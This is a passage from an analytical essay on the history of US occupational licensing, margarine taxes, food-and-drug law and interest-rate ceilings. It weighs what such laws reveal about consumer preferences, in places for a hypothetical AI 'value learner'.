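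Insurance payments would help mothers as well as consultants. *Breastfeeding Advocates*, a report by the Atlanta radio station WABE, described a consultant whose patients paid about $500 on average over a course of treatment. Insurers generally contracted only with licensed providers, so before the law these patients had to pay the whole bill themselves. But a state can give consultants a credential that insurers recognise without stopping anyone else from working. West Virginia's law on reviewing licensing bills lists a certification used only for medical reimbursement as a less restrictive alternative to a licence.

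The association also argued that a licence would make mothers safer. According to the USLCA's *Why Licensure for the IBCLC?* (2016), the many kinds of lactation provider confused the public, and a licence would identify those who had met a standard. This argument supports certification, since a protected title would clear up the confusion.

Georgia's legislature first considered the licence in 2013 and sent the bill for study to a council of state officials and legislators. The resulting report, the Georgia Occupational Regulation Review Council's *House Bill 363* (2013), records a unanimous vote against the bill. The council accepted that untrained advisers could in principle cause harm but found "no substantive evidence" that they had. This was limited evidence of safety, because the Better Business Bureau, the state's consumer protection office and its insurance department did not track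 complaints about lactation consultants and so could supply none.

The council had more evidence when it compared the two certificates. Its staff watched consultants at work in a large Atlanta hospital and heard from both sides. It concluded that most mothers wanted general help, and that counsellors were as qualified as board-certified consultants to give it in several settings, including hospitals. Georgia had 826 counsellors and 335 board-certified consultants, so excluding the counsellors might expose mothers to more harm because it would remove most of the people who could help them. Board-certified consultants also typically earned $5,000 to $10,000 a year more than counsellors. Their extra training may well justify the higher pay for difficult cases, but the bill would have made employers pay it for easy cases too.

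### The 2016 law

Representative Sharon Cooper was the first sponsor of the 2013 bill and sat on the council that advised against it. Two years later, *House Bill 649* (Cooper, Clark and colleagues, 2015) proposed a substantially similar licence. The council did not review the new bill, and the legislature passed it in 2016. From July 2018, anyone who provided "lactation care and services" for pay without a licence would risk a court injunction, and a fine for defying an order to stop.

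The law exempted doctors, nurses and some other health workers, as well as volunteers. An untrained volunteer could therefore give advice that a certified counsellor could not charge for. Exempting volunteers is odd if the legislature was concerned about bad advice, because free advice can be just as harmful. The exemption makes more sense as a concession to breastfeeding charities, or as a rule about who may earn money from the work.

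Lactation licences in other states were much less restrictive. Network for Public Health Law's *Creating an Equitable Landscape for Lactation Consultant Licensure in Rhode Island* (2023) compared the four states with such laws and described Georgia's as the most restrictive when enacted. New Mexico expressly lets unlicensed people provide lactation care, and Oregon lets counsellors do so, provided they do not claim to be licensed. These are in effect certification laws, and a value learner that relied on statutes' titles would wrongly read them as bans like Georgia's.

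Supporters of the Georgia law denied that it would put counsellors out of work. The National Lactation Consultant Alliance's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2022) argued that counsellors could go on teaching for pay under an exception for perinatal educators. Georgia's attorney general had read the law differently in 2018, advising that only licensed or exempt counsellors could provide the services it covered.

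The brief was more persuasive on training. A person could become a counsellor after a one-week class without ever holding a live infant, and a witness for the other side testified that counsellors should refer complicated problems, such as mastitis, to someone better qualified. This is a good reason to tell mothers which certificate an adviser holds, and perhaps to reserve a few clinical tasks for people with clinical training, but it does not justify stopping a counsellor from helping with an ordinary feed.

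The promised insurance payments were slow to come. A few months before the ban was due to begin, WABE reported that only two private insurers, Aetna and Kaiser, covered visits to board-certified consultants. Aetna was already paying for them in 2013, when no licence existed.

### The judgment

Mary Jackson, a counsellor with decades of experience, worked at the hospital that the council's staff had visited. After the law passed, her supervisor said Jackson would not be able to keep doing the same job. In 2018 Jackson sued the state together with Reaching Our Sisters Everywhere, a nonprofit that trains people to support breastfeeding, mainly in African-American communities. Lawyers from the Institute for Justice represented them through five years of litigation and two appeals, according to the institute's *Georgia Lactation Consultants*.

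Georgia's constitution protects a right to pursue a lawful occupation without unreasonable interference, and Boggs set out a test for applying it. The challenger must first show that the work is otherwise lawful and that the rule burdens it. The state must then name a specific interest in health, safety or public morals, though it need not prove that the rule serves that interest. Finally, the challenger must prove that the rule is not reasonably necessary. Protecting incumbents does not count as such an interest. A general wish for good quality does not count either, because every trade has some poor practitioners and the same argument would justify licensing every trade.

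The court had reasoned this way in 1939, when it struck down a licence for photographers because a bad photograph might disappoint a customer but wouldn't endanger anyone. In 1922, however, it had upheld a licence for barbers on the ground that dirty shops spread disease. Missouri's barbers' unions had used much the same argument to obtain their licence. A profession that can point to a health risk therefore has a considerable advantage in court, even if a milder rule would deal with the risk.

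Georgia defended the lactation law as a way to promote access to quality care. It did not argue that unlicensed consultants would injure anyone, and it admitted that it knew of no evidence of harm before or after the law passed. None of the experts or providers who gave evidence described an injury to a mother or baby by any kind of lactation provider. At oral argument, the state's lawyer suggested that bad advice might lead a mother to stop breastfeeding too early or to continue while her baby was underfed. Boggs dismissed this as speculation, and the court held unanimously that the law violated Georgia's constitution.

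The state may have defended the law half-heartedly. The defendant, Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, had voted against it as a legislator and welcomed the ruling in his office's press release, *Raffensperger Applauds Unanimous Georgia Supreme Court Decision Striking Unnecessary Licensing Requirements* (2023).

A value learner should rely more on the evidence behind the ruling than on the ruling itself. The evidence indicates that counsellors gave safe and competent help within the limits of their training, though it is less informative about difficult cases. A value learner could therefore reasonably treat hiring a counsellor for ordinary help as sound. The court did not decide why the legislature had acted, because Georgia's judges do not ask whether the justification a state offers is the real one. It also did not decide that hiring a counsellor is always a sound choice. A mother who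 pays for useless advice has lost something even if nobody is hurt, and the constitutional test disregards that loss.

### Protection as a purpose in the federal courts

Federal judges review economic regulation much more leniently. Under the usual test, a law survives if a court can think of any facts that would make it a rational way to serve a legitimate purpose. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether protecting an industry from competition is itself a legitimate purpose, and two of the main cases are about casket sales.

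In *Powers v. Harris* (2004), the Tenth Circuit considered an Oklahoma law that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets within the state. The plaintiffs wanted to sell caskets online, and the licence would have required them to train in embalming, which they did not intend to do. The court upheld the law. It held that a state may favour one local industry over its competitors simply to benefit that industry, as long as it violates no specific constitutional provision or federal statute. One judge agreed with the result but thought this holding went too far, since the legislature could have believed that the law protected grieving customers.

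The Fifth Circuit took the opposite view in *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), a case brought by Benedictine monks in Louisiana who made plain wooden caskets. It held that a law protecting an industry must also serve some other legitimate purpose, and the judges found none. Louisiana did not require a casket for burial, set standards for building one, or expect funeral directors to have any special knowledge of caskets. Restricting who could sell them therefore did nothing for public health and very little for the bereaved.

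Under either approach, a law's survival in federal court is poor evidence that customers were making mistakes. A court following *Powers* could uphold a law even if its only purpose was to enrich funeral directors. A court following *St. Joseph Abbey* would require another purpose, but a conceivable one would be enough. A defeat under such a lenient test is more informative, because it means the state's lawyers had every reason to find a plausible benefit and still could not name one that the judges believed.

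### How a sunrise review works

Courts consider a licence only after it has become law, and only if someone can afford to sue. Sunrise reviews take place before a licensing bill becomes law and assess more directly whether customers need protection. In a study published by the Institute for Justice, Sanchez and colleagues counted 22 states with laws providing for these reviews.

A review usually begins when a group applies for regulation or a legislator introduces a bill. An agency, auditor or legislative committee asks what harm the rule would prevent and whether that harm has occurred. It then weighs the likely costs and benefits, considers milder remedies and makes a recommendation, which the legislature can ignore. Sanchez and colleagues give kitchen inspections as an example of a milder remedy. Bad cooking can cause food poisoning, but no state licenses restaurant cooks, and states rely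 mainly on inspecting kitchens instead.

Colorado's 2006 review of dialysis technicians shows how thorough the process can be. The reviewers interviewed patients and technicians, visited clinics, examined training programmes and asked other agencies about complaints. Unusually, patients supported regulation. But their complaints concerned infection control and quality of care, and the reviewers found no evidence that certifying or licensing technicians would reduce the risk. Colorado later licensed them anyway. A request from patients is much better evidence of a real problem than one from technicians would be, but it is not evidence that a licence would solve the problem.

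Arizona's reviews were far less thorough. Legislative committees conducted them in one or a few meetings and seldom did their own research. They relied mostly on what the interested parties told them, often anecdotes or warnings about what might happen.

### What reviewers advised and legislatures did

Sanchez and colleagues collected 494 reviews from 15 states, covering 208 occupations between 1985 and 2017. In the reviews that named who had asked for regulation, industry groups made 83 per cent of the requests and consumers made 4 per cent. Consumers made 5 of their 14 requests jointly with an industry group, so even that small share overstates their role. Two-thirds of all the reviews considered a licence for a previously unlicensed occupation, while only 12 per cent considered certification or registration. These findings fit the national evidence that licences tend to follow the founding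 of professional associations.

Reviewers recommended a licence in 20 per cent of cases. This figure includes what the study calls distinct licences, which separate a speciality from an occupation the state already licenses, as when art therapists want a licence of their own. In 54 per cent of cases, reviewers advised against any new regulation. The study's summary states that about 80 per cent of reviews "declined to recommend" a licence, but that figure includes the 7 per cent that made no recommendation. Legislatures eventually enacted a new or distinct licence after 41 per cent of reviews, about twice as often as reviewers had recommended one.

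| State | Reviews | Reviewers recommended a new or distinct licence | Legislature enacted one by 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 36 | 72% | 64% |
| Colorado | 145 | 10% | 39% |
| Georgia | 38 | 16% | 26% |
| Hawaii | 44 | 14% | 48% |
| Vermont | 24 | 25% | 63% |
| Washington | 49 | 14% | 49% |
| All 15 states | 494 | 20% | 41% |

When a group asked for a new licence, legislatures enacted it 73 per cent of the time after a favourable review and 36 per cent of the time after a review that advised against any new regulation. Part of this gap may exist because a strong case persuades both reviewers and legislators. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish whether reviews prevent licences, because it has no comparison with states that lack reviews.

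Advocates who lost often tried again. Colorado's landscape architects requested a licence four times between 1989 and 2005, received a negative recommendation each time, and got their licence in 2007. When legislatures enacted a licence against reviewers' advice, they did so almost eight years after the first review on average, compared with about two years when the advice was favourable. Among occupations that a state reviewed more than once, reviewers recommended a new licence in 3 per cent of initial reviews and 22 per cent of final ones. The advocates may have brought better evidence, or reviewers may have grown tired of refusing.

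Among the occupations that more than one state reviewed, reviewers in different states agreed on a licence for only two, while legislatures agreed on a licence for fifteen. For example, eight states reviewed athletic trainers and seven eventually licensed them, although five of the eight reviewers had advised against it. This may be partly because states copy their neighbours. When Virginia's reviewers considered hair-removal specialists in 1999, they described pressure from national trade associations and from surrounding states that already regulated the work.

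### How far to trust the figures

The study's best-known finding is reported with two inconsistent figures. Sanchez and colleagues write that legislatures followed the reviewers in 65 per cent of the cases where reviewers had not recommended a licence, but also that legislatures declined to enact 189 of 273 such licences, which is 69 per cent. The institute's press release (Wimer, 2022) gives both figures in the same sentence.

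The 273 and the 65 per cent are probably based on different sets of reviews. The 273 includes only the final review of each occupation in each state and leaves out distinct licences, while the 65 per cent seems to cover every review. The study's other figures support this reading. Licences followed 41 per cent of 494 reviews, or about 203. Roughly a third of these licences, about 68, came after favourable advice, so about 135 followed the other 395 reviews. Legislatures therefore enacted licences after about 34 per cent of those 395 reviews and did not after about 66 per cent. Rounding could explain the one-point difference from 65.

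Neither version measures resistance to lobbying very well. In some of the 273 cases, advocates had asked only for certification or registration, so the 189 "declined" licences include some that nobody had requested. The 36 per cent enactment rate is more useful because it covers only requests for new licences, though it counts an occupation once for every review it went through. All these figures stop at 2018. Licences enacted against reviewers' advice took almost eight years on average, so some proposals that reviewers rejected after 2010 had probably not had time to succeed by then.

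Legislatures enacted 158 new licences after a review, and reviewers had not recommended 84 of them, slightly more than half. The 84 include Georgia's lactation licence, which the court had not yet struck down. A later section uses the review data to calculate how much an enacted licence should count as evidence.

The Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represented Jackson, has an obvious interest in these results. It said in a press release that only about one in eight of Georgia's lactation consultants had the board certification, whereas the court's figures of 470 board-certified consultants and 735 counsellors imply about two in five. The institute may have counted other kinds of provider. The study's main results are less open to this sort of slant, because they are counts of official recommendations and statutes that others could check. The institute's interest shows more in the interpretation,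 as when Sanchez and colleagues call the rejected requests "spurious".

A larger difficulty is that a negative recommendation may mean only that nobody proved the danger. Every sunrise law in the study requires some showing of harm before the state regulates, and most require the advocates to provide the evidence. For a small occupation whose customers have nowhere to complain, that evidence may not exist. Reviewers rarely, if ever, carried out a formal cost-benefit analysis. In the lactation case, Georgia's council concluded that it could not determine whether the licence would be worth its cost.

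Standards also varied between states. Colorado's reviewers recommended licences for previously unlicensed occupations in 8 per cent of cases and Arizona's in 61 per cent. Differences between the proposals are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Sanchez and colleagues attribute much of it to the quality of the research, and Arizona's reports were superficial, which supports that explanation. But Colorado's office is also proud of its record of restraining regulation, so its low rate may partly reflect its own preferences. A value learner should give an Arizona recommendation little weight in either direction. A favourable report from Colorado would be much stronger evidence that customers needed protection, because its reviewers looked hard for harm and were reluctant to recommend a licence.

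Legislatures can also stop requiring independent reviews. Arizona made its reviews of health occupations optional in 2018. According to the Georgia Office of Planning and Budget's *Georgia Occupational Regulation Review Council*, Georgia abolished its council on 1 May 2023, thirty days before the Supreme Court cited the council's lactation report. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Substitute to HB 76* (2023), which contained the repeal, also set rules for bare-knuckle boxing.

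## The 1886 margarine tax and the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act

Margarine was the first domestic food the United States government regulated. Congress taxed it from 1886 to 1950. In 1906 Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which covered food and medicine generally. Before each law, some sellers were deceiving their customers, and some producers wanted Congress to restrain their rivals. The 1906 Act dealt with deception mainly by requiring honest labels. The 1886 Act also required labels, but it taxed even correctly labelled margarine, so it penalised people who knew what they were buying.

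### A cheap rival to butter

The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès invented margarine, then called oleomargarine, in 1869. American meatpackers could make it from slaughter by-products. During the 1870s it cost less than half as much as butter, according to AIER, a free-market institute, and it soon became popular with working-class households. It was naturally pale grey, so some producers dyed it yellow, which made it more appetising and easier to pass off as butter.

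Dairy producers first sought help from the states. New York and Maryland passed labelling laws in 1877. By the mid-1880s, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*, 17 states regulated margarine's packaging and labels, and seven had banned its manufacture and sale.

In 1886 the campaign reached Congress. The Congressional Record includes a petition from two places in Pennsylvania for a tax of ten cents a pound on margarine, to save the dairy industry from ruin and protect butter buyers from fraud. It also includes a protest to the Senate from Pittsburgh's trades assembly that the tax would raise the price of "a cheap and wholesome food product". The assembly was partly defending jobs in margarine factories. But working people were also margarine's main customers, so the protest is some evidence that they wanted it and were not just being tricked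 into buying it.

Some supporters of the tax in Congress attacked margarine itself. Encyclopedia Dubuque reports that one of them, Representative Henderson of Iowa, compared it to the witches' brew in *Macbeth*. An opponent of the tax, John Adams of New York, proposed a tax on chicken incubators to protect the American hen too.

Congress settled on a tax of two cents a pound. It also required makers to mark and stamp their margarine, and it charged annual fees of $600 for manufacturers, $480 for wholesalers and $48 for retailers. For a small shop, the fee mattered more than the tax. A grocer who sold 20 pounds a week would have paid about 4.6 cents a pound in fees. The law also set a $50 fine for anyone who knowingly bought unstamped margarine, as the National Archives' *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Oleomargarine* (2015) notes, although the wording may have been aimed at dealers.

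### How often margarine passed as butter

Fraud was common, but its extent is hard to establish because successful frauds leave no record and many of the people who complained about fraud wanted margarine taxed. It continued after the 1886 Act. Around 1900, a congressional committee wrote in *Oleomargarine and Other Imitation Dairy Products* that many people who paid for butter were still getting margarine.

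The licence fees may have made this worse. A grocer had to pay $48 a year to sell margarine honestly, but could avoid the fee and charge more by calling it butter. The federal tax commissioner wanted to cut the dealers' fee by three quarters to reduce fraud. An 1888 report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, gives the number of American firms in the margarine trade as 7,302 before May 1887 and 1,584 in May and June. The newspaper attributed the fall partly to lower demand once sellers could no longer call margarine butter. If so, much of the earlier trade had depended on deception. But the fees would have driven out many small dealers anyway, and the second count covers only two months.

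Academic histories of the Act emphasise the dairy lobby. The title of Geoffrey Miller's 1989 article on butter and margarine places the episode at the "dawn of the special interest state". *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (Dupré 1999) uses interest-group theory to explain why margarine laws were so severe in the United States and even more so in Canada, which finally lifted its ban in 1949. According to AIER's summary, Dupré accepts that margarine makers frequently mislabelled their product. But dairy producers were not satisfied with proper labels, and they did best in states where they were unusually powerful compared with other farmers. Fraud alone can't easily explain that pattern, since buyers in other states were presumably no better at recognising margarine.

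### The penalty on yellow

Supporters of a higher tax had a serious argument that labels were not enough. Grocers sold butter and margarine from bulk containers, so a customer might never see the stamp on the tub. If yellow margarine cost the grocer as much as butter, he would not profit from substituting it. This argument justifies a tax only on margarine that looks like butter, and Congress eventually adopted that distinction. A bill printed in the Congressional Record (1901) set the tax at ten cents a pound on margarine coloured to imitate butter and a quarter of a cent on the rest, and these rates became law in 1902. The committee behind the bill argued that if margarine was as wholesome as its makers claimed, it would sell in its natural colour.

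However, the 1886 Act's definition of butter allowed added colouring, so dairies could keep dyeing it. A tax high enough to remove the grocer's gain from fraud also removed the saving for a family that wanted a cheap yellow spread. Representative William Cowherd of Missouri said the bill would make the working man eat his bread "unbuttered" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Tax Reform with a Side of Margarine*).

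Customers avoided the tax by buying white margarine, which makers sold with a separate dye, and kneading the colour in at home. Someone who dyes her own margarine knows that it isn't butter, so a value learner could infer with confidence that she wanted a yellow spread and wasn't mistaken about what it was. Diners in restaurants and boarding houses, however, never saw the package. Some states banned margarine there, which at least addressed a real risk of deception, although a notice on the wall would have done so too.

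By the 1940s shops sold margarine in individually labelled packages, which greatly reduced the scope for fraud, according to American Heritage. The tax survived until its political support weakened, as margarine came to contain more ingredients from American farms and Midwestern members of Congress came to represent soybean growers as well as dairy farmers. Congress repealed the tax in 1950, and in 1957 Americans ate more margarine than butter per head for the first time.

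A value learner should therefore read the clauses of the 1886 Act separately. The stamping rule is good evidence that people who asked for butter wanted butter and sometimes got something else. Reading the tax the same way would imply that a poor family was wrong to prefer a cheaper spread. Dairy producers claimed that margarine was unhealthy, but a two-cent tax would have been a strange response if Congress had believed them.

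### Food and medicine that buyers could not check

Other foods raised the same difficulty as yellow margarine. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, describe studies that found watered milk, "pure" lard mixed with cottonseed oil, and canned food containing undeclared glucose and preservatives. A member of Congress explained in 1885 that a buyer who fails to notice a shoe's paper sole in the shop will discover it when wearing the shoe and can punish the seller, but that it takes a laboratory to detect adulterated food. There was less evidence of danger than of deception. Scientists disagreed about preservatives, and there was little sign that manufactured food was poisoning people on a large scale.

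Patent medicines, remedies sold directly to the public under brand names, were more dangerous. In *Collier's* magazine in 1905, the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams estimated that Americans would spend $75 million on them that year and swallow large quantities of alcohol and opiates as a result. Someone who became dependent on a tonic without knowing it contained an opiate might keep buying it, and her purchases alone would suggest that she valued it highly.

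State laws already required accurate food labels, but only about half the states assigned an agency to enforce them, and no state could control production in other states. *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era* (Law 2024) argues that these state laws fit public-interest theory. Honest manufacturers and concerned consumers both supported the laws, and both stood to gain when dishonest producers had to disclose what they sold.

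At the federal level, producers spent years blocking one another. Makers of baking powder from cream of tartar wanted rules that would handicap cheaper powder made from alum, and by 1900 any wording provoked one side or the other. A bill against adulterated lard, supported by corn and hog farmers, passed the Senate in 1892, but cottonseed-oil producers stopped it in the House. The American Medical Association wanted controls on patent medicines, which were dangerous and competed with doctors. Newspapers that depended on patent-medicine advertisements lobbied against regulating the medicines. Large food companies wanted one national law because complying with dozens of state laws was expensive.

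Harvey Wiley, who ran the Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, worked harder than any other official for a federal law, which his bureau would enforce. Wiley fed preservatives to volunteers from the department, who became known as the "poison squad", and spoke regularly to women's clubs about adulteration. The bureau supplied campaigners with chemical analyses of patent medicines, and Wiley worked closely with Adams on the *Collier's* articles. After the articles appeared, women's groups and other consumers flooded Congress with petitions. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, added to the public anger, and the Act passed in June 1906.

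### Testing the explanations

Law and Libecap tested three explanations for the Act: that it answered a real market failure, that producers wanted to handicap their rivals, and that officials and journalists stirred up alarm for their own benefit. They compared the Senate's March 1903 vote on whether to consider a very similar bill with its February 1906 vote on the Act itself. The *Collier's* articles came between the two. Law and Libecap predicted each vote from the industries in a senator's state, the number of doctors there, and the dues that residents paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol. They controlled for the senator's party and ideology.

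In 1903 producers' interests predicted votes best. Senators from states that made straight whiskey, which is aged in barrels, were 42 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Senators from states that made cheaper blended whiskey or had large patent-medicine industries were less likely to vote yes. Dues to the temperance union had no clear effect. By 1906 the opposition from blended-whiskey and patent-medicine states had faded, while senators from straight-whiskey states were still 39 points more likely to vote yes. Temperance-union dues now had an effect too, and Law and Libecap estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in dues raised the chance of a yes vote by about 15 points.

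Law and Libecap conclude that all three explanations are partly right, and that the press broke the deadlock by making opposition politically damaging. The narrative evidence for this is good, but the voting evidence is weaker. The estimated effect of the temperance union rose by only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, so the change could be due to chance. The whiskey results depend on just seven states. The 1903 vote was only on whether to take up a bill, and by 1906 President Roosevelt had put pressure on Republicans. The Senate passed the Act by 63 votes to 4, yet only 71 per cent of the 1906 votes in the data are in favor, so Law and Libecap apparently counted absent senators as opponents.

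Even a perfect regression could not show whether journalists had informed the public or frightened it, because either would have made senators more responsive to consumers. The temperance union is also an imperfect stand-in for consumers, because its members objected to alcohol in medicine even when patients wanted it. They were on the same side as whiskey distillers, an alignment that economists call "bootleggers and Baptists." A value learner would do better to examine the products themselves, since chemical analysis could show that a tonic contained opium regardless of who had paid for the campaign against it.

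### Wiley and the distillers

The public-interest case was weakest for whiskey. Rectifiers made a cheaper kind by flavouring neutral spirits to resemble aged whiskey. High and Coppin (1988), in *Wiley and the Whiskey Industry*, studied Wiley's letters from 1904 to 1906 and found that straight-whiskey distillers supported his bill while rectifiers opposed it. They argue that both sides used the consumer mainly as a rhetorical device. Wiley accepted gifts of whiskey during the campaign.

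In 1904 the bureau defined whiskey as a grain spirit "properly aged in wood". High and Coppin point out that an American dictionary of 1806 had defined it simply as a spirit distilled from grain. The choice of definition largely decides whether a rectifier who sells unaged spirit as whiskey is deceiving his customers or selling them a cheap version of the product they asked for.

Campaigners also accused rectifiers of using poisons. Macy Scheck and Daniel Smith checked this accusation, as Smith describes in Econlib's *Straight Whiskey and Dirty Politics*. They found 25 chemical tests of whiskey reported in newspapers between 1850 and 1906, few of which detected poison. Rectifiers' recipe books rarely called for known poisons, and newspapers reported few accidental deaths outside the illegal trade, although wood alcohol killed 22 people in one New York case in 1900. Newspaper searches can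 miss slow poisoning, but on this evidence, cheap whiskey was unlikely to poison people.

Buyers may still have been paying for something they did not get. In a later book, Coppin and High argue that food regulation had no public-interest rationale because adulterated food had caused no health crisis. Law similarly objects that hidden ingredients can be a market failure even if nobody falls ill. This is a good defence of labels, but it does not settle what the word "whiskey" should mean. President Taft had that question reviewed in 1909, and the review considered, among other things, what consumers had understood by the word before the Act. Taft's compromise let rectifiers sell "blended whiskey" and reserved "straight" for the aged kind. Those labels helped the distillers, but they also let drinkers know what they were getting when they chose the cheaper bottle.

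### What enforcement changed

The producers who wanted the 1906 Act gained less from it than they expected. Wiley tried to enforce it in favour of straight whiskey and food made without preservatives, but his successors had weaker ties to industry. The bureau certified products and advised firms on quality, and food improved without many new barriers to entry. Law and Libecap regard this outcome as closer to public-interest theory than to capture.

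Buyers of patent medicines gained much less, even though these products were a major reason the public supported the Act. Labels had to disclose alcohol and opiates, but the bureau struggled to stop false claims about cures. Only 135 of the first 1,000 judgments under the Act concerned drugs, and a 1912 amendment required the bureau to prove fraud to win a conviction for a false claim about a cure. A value learner that relied on court records would infer that adulterated food had misled Americans far more often than quack medicine had. The chemical analyses and Adams's articles from before the Act are better evidence.

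## Interest-rate ceilings and the Uniform Small Loan Law

The Pure Food and Drugs Act mostly left people free to buy what they liked as long as the label was honest. An interest-rate ceiling, or usury law, is more restrictive because it forbids loans above a set rate even if the borrower understands the terms. A value learner that took such a law at face value would label every loan above the ceiling a mistake. American states have had these ceilings since colonial times, but 34 states passed a law between 1914 and 1943 that let licensed lenders charge poor borrowers several times the usual limit. Supporters of the ceiling and supporters of the exemption both said they were protecting poor borrowers.

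### Who wanted the ceilings

*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Benmelech and Moskowitz, 2010) compiles the maximum legal interest rates, and the penalties for exceeding them, in 33 states from 1787 to 1891. Limits of 6 to 10 per cent a year were common. Seventeen states abolished their limit at some point, and many changed it repeatedly. Virginia, for example, raised its limit twice and lowered it three times. States with low limits also tended to have harsh penalties, in some places as much as three times the sum lent, which suggests that legislators expected the limits to matter.

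Between 1865 and 1891, national banks' lending per head tended to rise in the year after a state raised its interest-rate limit, which suggests that the limits had some effect even though lenders could disguise interest as fees. The same banks' holdings of government bonds, which usury laws did not cover, did not rise with their lending, so the extra lending probably came from the change in the law and not from a general expansion of banking.

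The limits seem to have affected small borrowers most. After a state raised its limit by one percentage point, the number of farms under ten acres grew about 6 per cent faster over a decade, while the number over 1,000 acres grew about 13 per cent more slowly. A general boom would probably have helped both small and large farms. Benmelech and Moskowitz are cautious about treating their results on economic growth as causal, because states may have changed their limits for reasons connected with their economic prospects. The break-up of Southern plantations after the Civil War could also explain part of the pattern in farm sizes.

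A ceiling can help established borrowers. Suppose lenders need to earn 5 per cent. A landowner who is certain to repay can borrow at 5 per cent. A newcomer with one chance in twenty of repaying nothing must pay about 10.5 per cent, because out of twenty such borrowers, the nineteen who repay must cover the loss on the one who does not. A 6 per cent ceiling shuts out the newcomer but leaves the landowner's loan legal. The landowner may pay less than before, since lenders now have money to spare, and he faces fewer rivals for land, workers and customers. Federal Reserve research summarised in the ABA Banking Journal predicts that a cap on credit-card rates would also exclude risky borrowers, though the bankers' association publishes the journal and its members would lose from such a cap.

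If established landowners and manufacturers wanted ceilings for this reason, ceilings should have been lower where they had more power. Benmelech and Moskowitz measured their power by whether a state limited voting to landowners or taxpayers. Ceilings were about 1.3 percentage points lower under such rules, after accounting for lasting differences between states and national changes from year to year. These states were also 22 percentage points more likely to restrict who could form a company, which kept out competitors more directly than rate ceilings did.

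During financial crises, market rates rose and even wealthy borrowers sometimes could not get loans at the legal limit. States with wealth-based voting and states without it then raised their ceilings. These increases alone are weak evidence of motive, because a legislature that cared about the poor might also raise a ceiling when credit dried up. But five years after a crisis, the states with wealth-based voting had lowered their ceilings again by about 0.4 points more than the others. They had also kept their restrictions on forming companies throughout, which did not hurt established firms.

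Bankers do not appear to have been behind the ceilings. Limits were lowest where other laws suited established farmers and manufacturers, who wanted few competitors of their own but plenty of competition among banks. The limits had no clear relation to laws that protected existing banks. This nineteenth-century pattern fits the interests of wealthy people as borrowers rather than as lenders, whereas Glaeser and Scheinkman had argued in 1998 that rich voters would want high limits so that they could charge the poor more.

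Laws that plainly helped poor debtors followed a different pattern from usury limits. After the panic of 1819, nine frontier states passed laws that delayed the seizure of debtors' property, and five of them were loosening their usury limits at the time. Over the longer period, Benmelech and Moskowitz found no link between low usury limits and debt relief.

Benmelech and Moskowitz's evidence shows more clearly who stood to gain from the ceilings than who asked for them. It contains few petitions or letters from landowners, who could have gained from laws they never requested. Benmelech and Moskowitz allow that legislators may have meant to protect weak borrowers and made their situation worse. Religion may also have played a part, since states with more church seats per head had lower limits in 1850. Whichever explanation is right, a 6 per cent ceiling is poor evidence that people who paid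 10 per cent regretted it.

### The borrowers left outside

By the early twentieth century most states capped interest at 6 to 8 per cent a year. An example in Carruthers, Guinnane and Lee (2012), *Bringing “Honest Capital” to Poor Borrowers*, shows why nobody could make a living from small loans at those rates. A worker borrows $100 and repays the principal in twelve equal monthly instalments. Because the debt shrinks every month, the average balance is $54.17. At 42 per cent a year the lender collects $22.75 in interest. At 6 per cent it would collect $3.25, which would have to cover any defaults and the cost of finding the customer, checking his circumstances and collecting twelve payments.

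Illegal lenders filled the gap. According to *An Unlikely Alliance* (Anderson, Carruthers and Guinnane, 2014), they lent between $10 and $300 at rates that could reach 400 per cent a year or more. Some took a claim on the borrower's furniture, and others on his future wages. They usually hid the price in fees and commissions, and they arranged repayments so that a poor borrower repaid almost none of the principal. The usury laws made this illegal, but officials seldom enforced them, and the borrower had to bring the case. A salary lender could enforce his claim more easily, by threatening to tell the borrower's employer.

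Typical borrowers were clerks, teachers, firemen and postmen. Most were not reckless, and many borrowed because of illness or a lost job. In 1911 Arthur Ham, who was campaigning to change the law, estimated that cities of 30,000 or more people had one loan-shark victim for every twenty residents. He counted every customer of an illegal lender as a victim, but nobody seems to have disputed that the trade was large.

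### A foundation's remedy

Ham worked for the Russell Sage Foundation, a New York charity that Margaret Olivia Sage had set up in 1907 with $10 million from the fortune of her late husband, a financier. The foundation paid for Ham and Clarence Wassam, another Columbia University graduate student, to study small lending. Both concluded that demand was high, that usury laws made honest lending unprofitable, and that illegal lenders had therefore taken over the business.

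The foundation first promoted charitable lenders whose investors accepted limited dividends. Ham hoped these lenders would force commercial lenders to improve, but after a few years he decided they would not. By 1913 he believed the answer was to attract respectable commercial lenders, and that this required a higher legal rate. New Jersey passed the first law based on his proposals in 1914, limiting interest to 3 per cent a month. The foundation then settled on a standard text, the Uniform Small Loan Law, for every state to adopt.

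| | Ordinary usury law | Uniform Small Loan Law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum interest | Usually 6 to 8 per cent a year | 3.5 per cent a month, or 42 per cent a year |
| Loans covered | Loans in general | Loans of $300 or less |
| Fees | Common, as a disguise for interest | Banned |
| Lender | No special licence | Licensed, with a bond as security for good conduct |
| Enforcement | Borrower had to bring the case | Public officials, who could inspect the lender's records |

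Lenders also had to give each borrower a written statement of the loan and notify the employer and spouse of anyone who pledged wages. The $300 limit was about a fifth of a non-farm worker's annual earnings in the mid-1920s.

The central idea was to allow high interest rates if lenders stated them clearly. The foundation's staff had concluded that concealed charges hurt borrowers more than high rates did. They even opposed the Morris Plan banks, which advertised loans at 6 per cent but required deposits that raised the true cost to more than 15 per cent. Rolf Nugent, an economist at the foundation, admitted that these loans were cheaper than most similar ones, but he objected to them because borrowers could not see what they were paying.

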